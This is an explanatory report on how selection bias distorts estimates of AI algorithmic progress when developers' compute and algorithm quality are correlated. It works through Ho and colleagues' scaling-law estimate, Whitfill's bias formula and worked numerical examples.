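# Selection bias in estimates of AI algorithmic progress when compute and algorithm quality are correlated

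## How algorithmic progress is estimated from published models

Algorithmic progress in AI is the improvement over time in the performance that developers get from a given amount of computation or data. Researchers usually estimate its speed by collecting published models from a span of years, recording each model's performance and the computation used to train it, and calculating how fast the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen. They usually assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that the estimate tends to be too low if developers who train on a larger scale also have better algorithms than their contemporaries, and too high if they have worse ones. This error is called selection bias, and it can arise because developers chose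 the scale of each model themselves, and their choices may have been related to how good their algorithms were.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs to AI progress, and estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 per year. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI research could keep accelerating itself without more hardware or staff. In this model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than knowing all the other inputs exactly would together.

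### Why researchers count progress in compute saved

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters, N, times the number of training tokens, D. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are words or pieces of words. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train.

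The usual measure of performance is the loss, where lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, meaning that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

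Scaling laws are empirical formulas for how the loss falls as developers add parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the usual form in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that remains at any scale, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponents α and β are scaling slopes, which determine how fast the loss falls as parameters or data grow while the algorithm stays the same. Doubling the data cuts the last term by 19% if the slope is 0.3, but by less than 3% if it is 0.04.

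Two developers with the same compute can reach different losses because their algorithm quality differs. Algorithm quality is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute or data. It includes architecture, training method and the quality of the training text, because researchers can't distinguish a better algorithm from cleaner data using loss figures alone. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithm quality. For example, a developer who uses 10^21 FLOP with methods twice as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

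Algorithmic progress is commonly measured by the compute saved at equal performance, which can be compared with growth in budgets and improvements in chips. The fall in loss is simpler to report but harder to interpret, because the same fall takes little compute for a weak model and a great deal for a strong one. Hernandez and Brown introduced the compute-based approach for image recognition in 2020. They took the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, as a fixed target and found that later methods reached it with 44 times less compute, which meant that the compute required had halved every 16 months.

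Estimates based on a fixed performance target depend on which target is chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold between an easy and a difficult threshold. An early method can reach an easy target with a modest increase in compute, so better algorithms appear to save little. It may be unable to reach a hard target at any realistic scale, in which case the estimate attributes nearly all the progress to algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted one formula, modelled on a scaling law, to all the models at once and calculated the rate of progress from its coefficients. Anson Ho, who later applied the method to language models, wrote in a blog post, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), that it needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to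 be exactly true. He also distinguished two quantities that are often confused, the extra compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match those of 2024, and the compute that 2024 algorithms could do without and still match those of 2020. The two are equal if quality multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale, but otherwise they may differ.

This report expresses rates of progress as logarithmic growth rates, which simplifies the later algebra because the growth rates of quantities that multiply each other add. For example, if the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, it halves 12/8.4 = 1.43 times a year. Efficiency then grows by a factor of 2^1.43, about 2.7, per year, which is a logarithmic growth rate of ln 2.7 = 0.99. Algorithmic progress, g, is the yearly increase in the natural logarithm of average algorithm quality, and ĝ is the estimate of g from a data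 set.

### The estimate of Ho and colleagues

The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The estimate is observational because it uses data from models that developers chose to build and publish, rather than from a controlled experiment in which the researcher decides what to train.

Ho and colleagues searched the literature for models tested on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with a larger and a smaller version, or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Researchers had used these tests for many years, so old and new models could be compared. The search found some 400 models in more than 200 papers, and the team tested 25 models itself. About 231 models, from 2012 to 2023, had the required data on perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training data size.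 The team then removed about 50 of these by limiting each paper to three models, so that a few publications with many variants would not dominate. Somewhat under half of the models were transformers, the architecture introduced in 2017 and used in current chatbots. Most of the others were recurrent networks, which transformers displaced. The team excluded several kinds of models that it expected to scale differently, including those that retrieve text from a database or learn from a larger model's outputs.

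The next step was to put time into the scaling law. Ho and colleagues assumed that a year of progress makes every parameter and every token worth more by a constant factor. If t is the number of years since some reference date, a model with N parameters and D tokens performs like one from the reference date with N·e^(g_N·t) parameters and D·e^(g_D·t) tokens. Putting these effective quantities into the formula, and leaving out E, gives

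L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−α·g_N·t) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−β·g_D·t)

g_D is calculated from two quantities that can be estimated from the data. The first, β·g_D, is how fast the loss falls with the date when D stays the same. The second, β, is how fast the loss falls with D when the date stays the same. Dividing the first by the second gives g_D, and the same calculation for parameters gives g_N. Because compute is proportional to N times D, algorithmic progress increases effective compute at the rate g_N + g_D.

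The published time coefficient for data was 0.036 and the slope was 0.040, a ratio of 0.90 per year. For parameters, the figures were 0.004 and 0.068, a ratio of 0.06. The ratios sum to 0.96 in natural logs, which means the required compute halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues reported 8.4 months, the median from bootstrapping, which repeats the fit on random samples of models drawn from the original sample. In 95% of the repetitions, the halving time was between 4.5 and 14.3 months.

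The same logic is easier to see with a single input. Let C be compute and suppose that E is negligible. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = constant − β·ln C − β·g·t

and ĝ is again the coefficient on time divided by the coefficient on log compute. A ratio is sensitive to its denominator. Ho and colleagues tried a version with compute as the only input, and it gave a slope of 0.004 and a doubling time for effective compute of one to five months. They set the result aside as implausible, on the ground that the formula ignores the need to balance parameters against data, and it also did far worse than any other version at predicting models that it had not seen. Still, the episode shows how the method behaves. A regression that finds little benefit from compute has to put the improvement somewhere, and the only other place is the date.

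The main result held up fairly well when the specification changed. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the formula by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each variant to the rest and checking its prediction for the missing model. The ten best variants together gave a median of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Restoring E gave 8.8 months. Counting every token seen in training, including repeats, gave 9.1 months if the team assumed a single pass through the data when a paper didn't report the number of passes, and 3.5 months if it dropped those papers. The split between parameters and data was much less stable. The combined effect of the two time coefficients was reasonably well determined, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, because a high value for one went with a low value for the other.

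Ho later gave a wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times per year, calculated on updated data, in a newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The central estimate did not change. The post also mentions a bug that Whitfill had found in the original code, which made little difference to the numbers. The figures compare as follows in the three notations.

| | Required compute halves every | Efficiency gain per year | Growth rate in logs |
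|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 8.4 months | 2.7× | 0.99 |
| Original interval, slow end | 14.3 months | 1.8× | 0.58 |
| Original interval, fast end | 4.5 months | 6.3× | 1.85 |
| Later interval, slow end | 20.5 months | 1.5× | 0.41 |
| Later interval, fast end | 2 months | 64× | 4.16 |

Later studies using other data have tended to find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same definition with a capability score that combines many tests, and its central estimate is a factor of about 6 per year. All of these figures mainly concern initial training on large amounts of text. There is too little public data on the compute used in later stages, such as training a model to reason at length, to make a comparable estimate.

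### The assumption of equal quality

In the formula of Ho and colleagues, algorithm quality depends only on the date. Two models from the same month have the same algorithm quality, even if one comes from a leading company and the other from a university group with a few graphics cards. Whitfill remarked that, taken literally, this means no company had better algorithms than another in 2025, and none was ahead of academia. Ho agreed in his newsletter post, calling the assumption "clearly false". *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) drops the assumption and estimates a separate effect for each developer alongside the effect of publication date.

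A more realistic description adds a term for each model. Log quality is then g·t + ε, where ε is the model's hidden quality: the amount by which its log quality lies above or below the average for its date. The data set has no column for it. By construction ε averages zero and has no trend over time, because any trend is already part of g. In the single-input equation it adds one more term on the right:

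ln L = constant − β·ln C − β·g·t − β·ε

Leaving out the last term can bias the estimate, depending on how ε is related to the other variables. Economists studying farming faced the same problem long ago.

A regression finds the coefficients that bring a formula's predictions as close as possible to the data. A farm economist might collect the harvest, land, labour and feed of several hundred farms and estimate how much the harvest rises with each input when the others stay the same. The gap between a farm's actual and predicted harvest is its residual. Some of that gap is weather and luck, and some may be the farmer's skill, which affects the harvest but is hard to measure. If the regression leaves skill out, skill is an omitted variable. In 1944 Tintner and Brownlee left management out of their study of Iowa farms because they had no satisfactory index for it.

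A skilled farmer who knows that extra feed will pay off has a reason to buy more of it. Farmers who use more inputs then harvest more because of both their inputs and their skill, and a regression that includes only inputs attributes both effects to the inputs. This bias would disappear if skilled and unskilled farmers used the same inputs on average, and omitting skill would then only make the residuals larger. Mundlak (1998), in *Production and Supply*, described the bias in a sample of family farms in Israel. In the ordinary regression, the responses to the inputs added up to about 1, so 10% more of every input went with a harvest about 10% larger. Once the analysis allowed for lasting differences between farms, the sum dropped to about 0.8. Mundlak's explanation was that the farmer knows the quality of the management and the statistician does not.

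### Imprecision and bias

An estimate like that of Ho and colleagues can go wrong in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both involve a correlation with compute.

One problem is that compute rises over time, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of algorithmic progress. Suppose that all developers in a given year trained at the same scale, and that this scale grew fivefold a year (1.6 in natural logs), the rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the most compute-intensive models. Suppose also that log loss fell by 0.10 a year. A slope of 0.05 with algorithmic progress of 0.4 would account for this, since 0.05 × (1.6 + 0.4) = 0.10. So would a slope of 0.04 with progress of 0.9, or a slope of 0.025 with progress of 2.4. All three cases would fit the data equally well, although they correspond to efficiency gains of 1.5, 2.5 and 11 times per year.

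Models of the same date differ in scale, which helps separate the effect of compute from that of algorithmic progress. The slope on log compute is estimated from detrended compute, which is the distance of a model's log compute above or below the trend for its date. If that distance varies little relative to the noise, many combinations of slope and progress fit almost equally well, and the estimate is imprecise. Ho and colleagues list among their limitations that scaling and better algorithms arrived at the same time, which makes their contributions hard to separate. The confidence interval reflects this uncertainty, and more models of varied scale would reduce it.

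The other problem is a correlation between detrended compute and hidden quality among models of the same date. If the models above the compute trend also have better algorithms than average, their low loss has two causes, and the regression attributes both to scale, as it did with the farmers' inputs. The estimated slope is then too steep and ĝ too low. If they have worse algorithms, the slope is too flat and ĝ too high. Differences in quality between developers do not bias the central estimate if they are unrelated to compute, so the estimate is not discredited merely because the assumption of equal quality is false.

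A bootstrapped interval does not reveal this bias, because every resample contains the same correlation. The econometrics textbook chapter *Omitted Variable Bias* shows that a larger data set does not help either, since the estimate settles on a value other than the true one as observations accumulate. Ten times as many models, collected in the same way, would cut the interval to about a third of its width, but it would still be centred on the wrong value.

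There are two reasons to suspect that compute and algorithm quality are correlated in AI. First, the slopes that Ho and colleagues found are much flatter than those from some controlled experiments, although that gap has other possible explanations. Second, developers know more about the quality of their algorithms than the statistician does. Whitfill points out that a laboratory can observe this quality in small trial runs before it decides how much compute to use for the final model.

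## Why comparing models with equal compute can mislead

A hypothetical example with two developers and two years shows how a link between compute and algorithm quality distorts the estimate. Both quantities are measured in powers of ten, so compute of 0 is a reference amount, 1 is ten times that amount and 2 is a hundred times. In year 0, the smaller developer trains a model with compute 0 and the larger developer trains one with compute 1. A year later, each uses ten times as much, so the smaller developer trains at 1 and the larger at 2. Both developers' algorithms improve by 0.5 powers of ten (3.16-fold) over the year, and a sound method should recover this number.

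In the first version of the example, the larger developer's algorithms are 3.16 times better than the smaller one's in both years. Measured in powers of ten, the larger developer's quality is therefore 0.25 above the year's average, and the smaller developer's is 0.25 below. A model's effective compute is its compute multiplied by its quality, so the two add when measured in powers of ten. For simplicity, each model's test score equals its effective compute on this scale, so ten times more compute with the same algorithm always adds 1 point. The researcher knows each model's score, compute and year, but not its quality. The second version is identical except that the larger developer has the worse algorithms.

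| Model | Compute | Quality if the larger developer is better | Score | Quality if the larger developer is worse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0, smaller developer | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Year 0, larger developer | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Year 1, smaller developer | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Year 1, larger developer | 2 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

A researcher could hold compute constant by comparing the two models trained at a compute level of 1. If the larger developer is better, both models score 1.25 even though they were trained a year apart, so the researcher concludes that algorithms did not improve. If the larger developer is worse, the scores are 0.75 and 1.75, so the researcher estimates a gain of 1 point when the true improvement was worth 0.5.

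A regression on all four models does no better. It estimates how much the score rises with compute among models of the same year, uses this slope to predict how much the growth in compute should have raised scores between the years, and attributes the rest of the rise to algorithms. In both versions, average compute rises tenfold and the average score rises by 1.5 points, from 0.5 to 2.0. If the larger developer is better, its model scores 1.5 points higher than the smaller one's each year with ten times the compute. The slope is then 1.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, so compute accounts for the entire rise and the estimate is 1-fold progress a year, which means no progress. If the larger developer is worse, its model scores only 0.5 points higher, so compute accounts for 0.5 of the 1.5 points and leaves 1 point for algorithms. At 0.5 points per tenfold increase, 1 point corresponds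 to a 100-fold increase in compute, so the regression gives an estimate of 100-fold progress a year. Whitfill's general formula for the bias gives the same two answers.

### The matching error and the slope error

Two things have gone wrong, and a researcher can make either mistake without the other.

Comparing models with equal compute can mislead because equal-compute models from different years tend to come from different parts of the field. Compute grows every year, so an amount that puts a developer at the top of the field one year puts it at the bottom the next. In the example, the matched models are the old leader in compute and the new follower. The difference between their scores reflects a year of algorithmic progress minus the leaders' advantage in algorithm quality. If that advantage equals a year of progress, the two models score the same and the comparison shows no progress.

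The regression gives the wrong slope, meaning the wrong estimate of how much performance improves with compute. In the example, ten times more compute adds 1 point, but the regression estimate is 1.5 if the larger developer has better algorithms and 0.5 if it has worse ones, because the developer's score reflects both its compute and its algorithms. Using this slope leads to errors in both the estimate of how much improvement over time is due to growing compute and the conversion of the remaining improvement into compute saved.

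Estimates from real data are also sensitive to this exchange rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the slope within three generations of Llama, Meta's family of openly available models. Models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. Llama 2 gives a slope of 0.20 capability units per natural log of compute, and Llama 3.1 gives 0.12. With the flatter slope, the improvement attributed to algorithms rises from 0.26 to 0.40 units a year, and each unit is equivalent to a larger increase in compute. The central estimate of progress rises from 4-fold to 20-fold a year, even though the other models in the data are the same. This comparison shows how much an error in the slope can change the estimate of progress, but it doesn't show that selection made the slopes differ.

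If the researcher knew that the true slope was 1, applying it to all four invented models would give the right estimate in both versions. Average scores rose by 1.5 points, and compute accounts for 1 of them, which leaves 0.5 for algorithmic progress. This works because the better and worse developers cancel out in each year's average. Knowing the slope would not correct the estimate from the matched pair, which would still show no progress in one version and tenfold progress in the other, because the old leader and the new follower would still not be comparable.

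### Why more controls and more models do not help

Controlling for the year does not remove the problem. The regression already does this, and its slope of 1.5 or 0.5 comes from comparing the two developers within the same year. Because the date is the same for both, compute is the only recorded difference that could explain why one scores higher. Dividing time more finely doesn't change this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which covers 809 language models, tests replacing its three broad periods with single quarters or smooth trends, and the results barely change. That is reassuring about the treatment of time, but two models from the same quarter can still differ in quality as well as compute.

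Adding more models of the same kind does not help either. In year 2, the smaller developer trains at compute 2 and the larger at compute 3, so the smaller developer's new model has the same compute as the larger developer's earlier one. In the version where the larger developer is better, both of these models score 2.75. The researcher now has two independent comparisons that show no progress, and will probably be more confident in the wrong answer.

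A perfect fit does not rule out selection bias. In both versions the regression passes exactly through all four points, and if the researcher leaves out any one model and fits the line to the other three, it predicts the missing score perfectly. Ho and colleagues chose among their formulas with a similar test, which is a reasonable way to compare formulas but cannot detect selection. The biased slope is the right one for predicting the score of another model from the same population, because there high compute is a sign of better (or worse) algorithms. It is wrong for predicting what happens when somebody changes compute without changing the algorithm. If the smaller developer received ten times more compute, its score would rise by 1 point, but the regression would predict a rise of 1.5 or 0.5, depending on the version.

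### A wider range of compute

A wider compute gap between developers would reduce the bias. Suppose the larger developer has a thousand times more compute than the smaller one each year, so that, in powers of ten, they train at 0 and 3 in year 0 and at 1 and 4 in year 1. Their algorithms still differ by 3.16-fold. The larger developer scores 3.5 points higher if its algorithms are better, or 2.5 points higher if they are worse. Dividing by three powers of ten gives a slope of 1.17 or 0.83, much closer to 1. No two models now have the same compute, so the regression compares points along its fitted lines instead.

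| Gap in compute within a year | Larger developer's algorithms | Estimated slope | Points credited to a year of algorithms | Estimated progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | better | 1.5 | 0 | 1-fold |
| 10-fold | worse | 0.5 | 1 | 100-fold |
| 1,000-fold | better | 1.17 | 0.33 | 1.9-fold |
| 1,000-fold | worse | 0.83 | 0.67 | 6.3-fold |
| Either | equal | 1 | 0.5 | 3.16-fold (the truth) |

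The errors remain but are much smaller. The estimate is too low by a factor of about 1.6 in the first version and too high by a factor of about 2 in the second. The size of the error depends on how much quality changes for each tenfold change in compute, so a quality gap of half a power of ten causes a larger error when compute differs tenfold than when it differs a thousandfold. If the quality gap also tripled on a log scale, to 1.5 powers of ten (about 32-fold), the estimates would again be 1-fold and 100-fold.

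The 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* give a rough idea of how large these gaps are in practice. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times more than one at the 5th, which is close to the wider gap in the example. The spread at any one date must be narrower, because these models were released over two and a half years. The estimated differences in efficiency can be much larger than 3.16-fold. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times more efficiently than those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times more efficiently. Among the models of the ten main developers, after adjusting for developer and date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th.

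These figures do not mean that the bias is enormous, because they include noise in the test scores and specialisation in particular subjects, and only the part of a quality difference that is correlated with compute causes bias. The 41-fold figure doesn't measure that part, because it comes from the residuals of a regression on compute. Least squares makes those residuals uncorrelated with compute by construction, so the slope already includes any tendency for more efficient models to be larger.

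### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Ho's newsletter post for Epoch AI mentions a pair of models for which assuming equal algorithm quality leads to an absurd result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the two companies' algorithms were equally good at any given time, one month of progress must have cut the compute needed by a factor of five. At that rate, efficiency would increase by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. The sensible reading is that OpenAI, for whatever reason, needed less compute than xAI to reach this level of performance, so the fivefold difference between the companies does not measure a month of progress.

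The same post offers a more plausible pair as evidence that the compute needed falls several-fold a year. It compares OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, with the company's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025. The newer model used about the same training compute but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Ho converted the gap in scores into compute using the relationship between score and compute among OpenAI's GPT models without reasoning training, and estimated an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. Over the just over five years between the releases, that compounds to roughly 40-fold to 4,000-fold.

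GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b appear to have used about the same training compute. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for gpt-oss-120b and almost ten times fewer for gpt-oss-20b, or a little over 210,000. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, that is also about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

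GPT-3 was among the largest training runs of its time, but by 2025 the same amount of compute was modest. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* lists Grok-3, released in February of that year, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1,500 times more than gpt-oss-20b. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are therefore like the matched pair in the invented example, with GPT-3 as the old leader in compute and gpt-oss-20b as the new follower.

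But OpenAI built both models, so its lead over other developers largely cancels out, provided the lead was about as large in 2025 as in 2020. Comparing the two would understate the average developer's progress if the lead had narrowed and overstate it if the lead had widened. Having the same developer makes this comparison considerably better than one between, say, GPT-3 and a university's 2025 model.

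OpenAI's models can still differ from each other in quality, and gpt-oss-20b had help that GPT-3 lacked. The abstract of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* mentions large-scale distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that the usual compute count covers only the small model's own training, while a full count would also include the compute used to train the larger model and produce its outputs. It cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute.

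If distillation saved gpt-oss-20b as much as it saved DistilBERT, it would account for a factor of almost 2 per year between the two releases. Everything else would then account for a factor of 1 to 2.6 per year, down from Ho's range of 2 to 5. DistilBERT is a much older and smaller model, so this is only a rough guide to how large the effect could be. Distillation is also a real improvement in method, and one could reasonably count it as algorithmic progress. But someone with only 3 × 10^23 FLOP and no larger model to learn from could not use it, and in that sense the two models did not have equal compute.

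OpenAI also trained gpt-oss-20b to reason at length before answering. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that such training can replace roughly nine-tenths of the initial training compute at equal performance, though this varies widely between tests. Longer reasoning seems to have only a small effect on MMLU scores. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b scores 80.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 85.3% at its highest. GPT-3 scored about 44%, so most of the gap between the two models is present even when gpt-oss-20b reasons briefly.

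The conversion into compute also has a slope error, which probably makes the estimate too low. OpenAI typically raised training compute about 100-fold from one GPT generation to the next, and its algorithms improved over the same years. A line through successive generations therefore overstates the gain from compute alone. Suppose the line runs from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a little under three years later, and algorithms improved threefold a year over that period. Effective compute then grew by about 3.3 powers of ten while compute grew by 2, so the slope is about two-thirds too steep. With the correct slope, the lower end of Ho's range would be about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2-fold.

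## The formula for the direction and size of the bias

Whitfill derives the bias for a simplified scaling law in which training data is the only input. The simplification assumes that models have so many parameters that adding more would not lower the loss, and that the irreducible loss E is zero. Only the data term of the scaling law then remains, and taking logarithms turns it into a straight-line relationship:

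ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β·g·t − β·ε

As before, D is the number of training tokens and β is the scaling slope for data. Because data is the only input, g here is the yearly growth in how much developers get out of each token. The algebra is the same if compute is the only input, with ln C in place of ln D.

Whitfill defines hidden quality, ε, as the residual from a straight-line fit of log quality against time. It is therefore uncorrelated with the date, but it may be correlated with dataset size. Because ε is hidden, a researcher can only regress ln L on ln D and t. The values that the coefficients of this regression approach as the number of models grows determine the bias.

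### Deriving the formula

The first step is to split log dataset size into a trend and a deviation from it:

ln D = a + δ·t + u

Here a is a constant, δ is the yearly growth of log dataset size across the sample, and u is the detrended dataset size, with variance v. A model with u = 0 used a typical amount of data for its date.

Hidden quality can be split in a similar way, into a part that rises or falls with u and a remainder e:

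ε = s·u + e

The selection coefficient s is the covariance of u and ε divided by v. If s is 0.5, a model with ten times the typical amount of data for its date has, on average, algorithms 10^0.5 (about 3.2) times better than the average for that date. The remainder e is uncorrelated with u by construction. It is also uncorrelated with the date, because neither ε nor u has a trend.

Since u equals ln D − a − δ·t, hidden quality can be written in terms of the two variables that the researcher does have. Substituting it into the first equation gives

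ln L = constant − β·(1 + s)·ln D − β·(g − δ·s)·t − β·e

The only unobserved term left is e, which is unrelated to both ln D and t and therefore acts as ordinary noise. In a large sample, the regression gives a slope of β(1 + s) instead of β, and a time coefficient of β(g − δs) instead of βg. The estimate of algorithmic progress is the time coefficient divided by the slope, and β cancels:

ĝ = (g − δ·s) / (1 + s)

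Whitfill reaches the same result by solving the two equations, one for each variable, that any least-squares fit must satisfy. The result also follows from the standard formula for omitted variables in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024). The error in an included variable's coefficient is the omitted variable's effect multiplied by the included variable's coefficient when the omitted variable is regressed on the included ones. Hidden quality has an effect of −β on log loss, and regressing hidden quality on ln D and t gives coefficients of s and −δs.

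The slope includes the factor 1 + s because, as in the farmers' example, the regression attributes the effect of hidden quality to data. The time coefficient also changes, which is less obvious because hidden quality has no trend. Suppose that β is 0.1, g is 1, δ is 1.4 and s is 0.5. Log loss then falls by 0.1 × (1 + 1.4) = 0.24 a year, of which 0.14 comes from growing datasets and 0.10 from better algorithms. The regression has a slope of 0.15, so it attributes 0.15 × 1.4 = 0.21 to growing datasets and only 0.03 to algorithms. Dividing by the inflated slope lowers the estimated rate of algorithmic progress further, to 0.03/0.15 = 0.2, a fifth of the true rate.

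Adding δ to both sides of the formula gives a simpler version:

ĝ + δ = (g + δ) / (1 + s)

The sum g + δ is the growth of effective data, meaning data multiplied by algorithm quality. Because of selection, the estimate of this sum is its true value divided by 1 + s. The researcher then subtracts the known growth in data, so all of the error ends up in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

Economists call the farmers' problem "transmission bias", and Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers trace it to a 1944 paper by Marschak and Andrews. Economists studying production often want the slopes themselves, but here the final estimate is divided by the slope. Estimating too flat a slope, which would be a modest error in a study of farms, can therefore cause a very large error in an estimate of algorithmic progress.

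The formula reproduces the results for the four hypothetical models. In that example, the larger developer's compute is half a power of ten above the trend each year, and its algorithms are a quarter of a power of ten better than average, so s is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Compute grows by one power of ten a year and algorithm quality by half a power of ten. The estimate is therefore (0.5 − 1 × 0.5)/1.5 = 0 powers of ten, or 1-fold, which means no progress. If the larger developer has the worse algorithms, s is −0.5 and the estimate is (0.5 + 0.5)/0.5 = 2 powers of ten, or 100-fold. Widening the compute gap to a thousandfold puts the larger developer 1.5 powers of ten above the trend. The two values of s become 1/6 and −1/6, and the estimates become 1.9-fold and 6.3-fold.

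### The theorem and its conditions

Subtracting g from the formula for ĝ gives the bias:

ĝ − g = −(g + δ)·s / (1 + s)

Whitfill's Theorem 1 concerns its sign. In a large sample, the bias has the opposite sign to the covariance between log dataset size and hidden quality, provided that four conditions hold:

- Datasets grew over time (δ > 0).
- More data lowers the loss when the algorithm stays the same (β > 0).
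- Algorithms improved over time (g > 0).
- The covariance between log dataset size and hidden quality is greater than −v, which is the same as s > −1.

In the formula, g + δ is positive if datasets grew and algorithms improved, and 1 + s is positive if s is greater than −1. The bias then has the opposite sign to s, which has the same sign as the covariance because v is a variance.

Whitfill describes the conditions on δ, β and g as very mild, but they are stricter than necessary. In their place, the proof only needs g + δ to be positive, so the result would still hold if datasets had shrunk slowly while algorithms improved quickly. The proof also needs v > 0, because otherwise the researcher could not separate the effect of data from the effect of date.

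The condition that s is greater than −1 limits how strongly better algorithms can be associated with smaller datasets. At exactly −1, a developer with a tenth of the typical amount of data has, on average, algorithms ten times better than is typical, so its effective data is the same as a typical developer's. This would happen if all developers aimed for the same performance and used only as much data as they needed to reach it. Models of the same date would then have the same loss whatever their size, and the estimated slope, which the researcher divides by, would be zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 come close to this case for compute rather than data, since they performed about equally well with very different amounts of compute.

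As s falls towards −1, the estimate of progress grows without limit. When s is below −1, the estimate is negative, because the slope has changed sign while the time coefficient is still positive. The theorem's rule that a negative covariance makes the estimate too high then fails, because the estimate is too low. Whitfill illustrates a negative covariance by supposing that Anthropic's algorithms are so good that the company can release a better model with modest data than xAI can with massive data. If those were the only two models in the sample, more data would go with worse performance, and s would be below −1. The theorem would apply only if other models, whose dataset sizes differ for unrelated reasons, brought s back above −1.

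A researcher can check this condition without observing hidden quality. The estimated slope is β(1 + s), so if more data helps, s is greater than −1 whenever the estimated slope is positive. Ho and colleagues estimated a data slope of 0.040, with a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.062, so their data appear to meet the condition. But s could still be between −1 and 0, where the overestimate can be very large.

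### What determines the size of the bias

The selection coefficient depends on three quantities:

s = ρ·σ_ε / σ_u

Here ρ is the correlation between hidden quality and detrended dataset size, σ_ε is the standard deviation of hidden quality, and σ_u, the square root of v, is the standard deviation of detrended dataset size. The bias is therefore larger when the correlation is stronger, when developers differ more in hidden quality, and when they differ less in detrended dataset size. The formula does not include the scaling slope β or the number of years the sample covers, though a different period could affect the bias by changing the growth rates or the pattern of selection.

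*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* gives enough information to estimate s with compute as the input. It reports a 41-fold gap in model efficiency between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and a 1,321-fold gap in compute between the 5th and 95th. If both distributions were lognormal, the standard deviations of their natural logarithms would be about 1.4 and 2.2, and a correlation of 0.3 would give an s of about 0.2. This estimate is rough because compute varies less among models of the same date, and because the efficiency gap includes noise but leaves out lasting differences between developers.

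The table shows the rate of progress a researcher would estimate for different values of s if the true rate were 1 in natural logarithms, or 2.7-fold a year. Compute is the only input and grows at 1.4, or roughly fourfold a year. Ho and colleagues cite about that rate, a doubling every six months, for training compute since the start of deep learning.

| Selection coefficient s | Estimated slope ÷ true slope | ĝ (true value: 1) | Estimated efficiency gain per year |
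|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.5 | −6.2 | 0.002-fold |
| −1 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| −0.75 | 0.25 | 8.2 | about 3,600-fold |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 30-fold |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 6.0-fold |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.7-fold |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.52 | 1.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.2-fold |
| 0.71 | 1.71 | 0 | 1-fold |
| 1 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.8-fold |

Even modest selection changes the estimate considerably. With the s of 0.2 from the rough calculation above, the estimate would be 1.8-fold a year, and with an s of −0.2 it would be 5-fold.

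Negative selection causes a larger error than positive selection of the same size. Selection of 0.5 lowers ĝ by 0.8, while selection of −0.5 raises it by 2.4. When better algorithms go with more compute, ĝ can never fall below −δ, however strong the selection, but when better algorithms go with less compute, ĝ can rise without limit.

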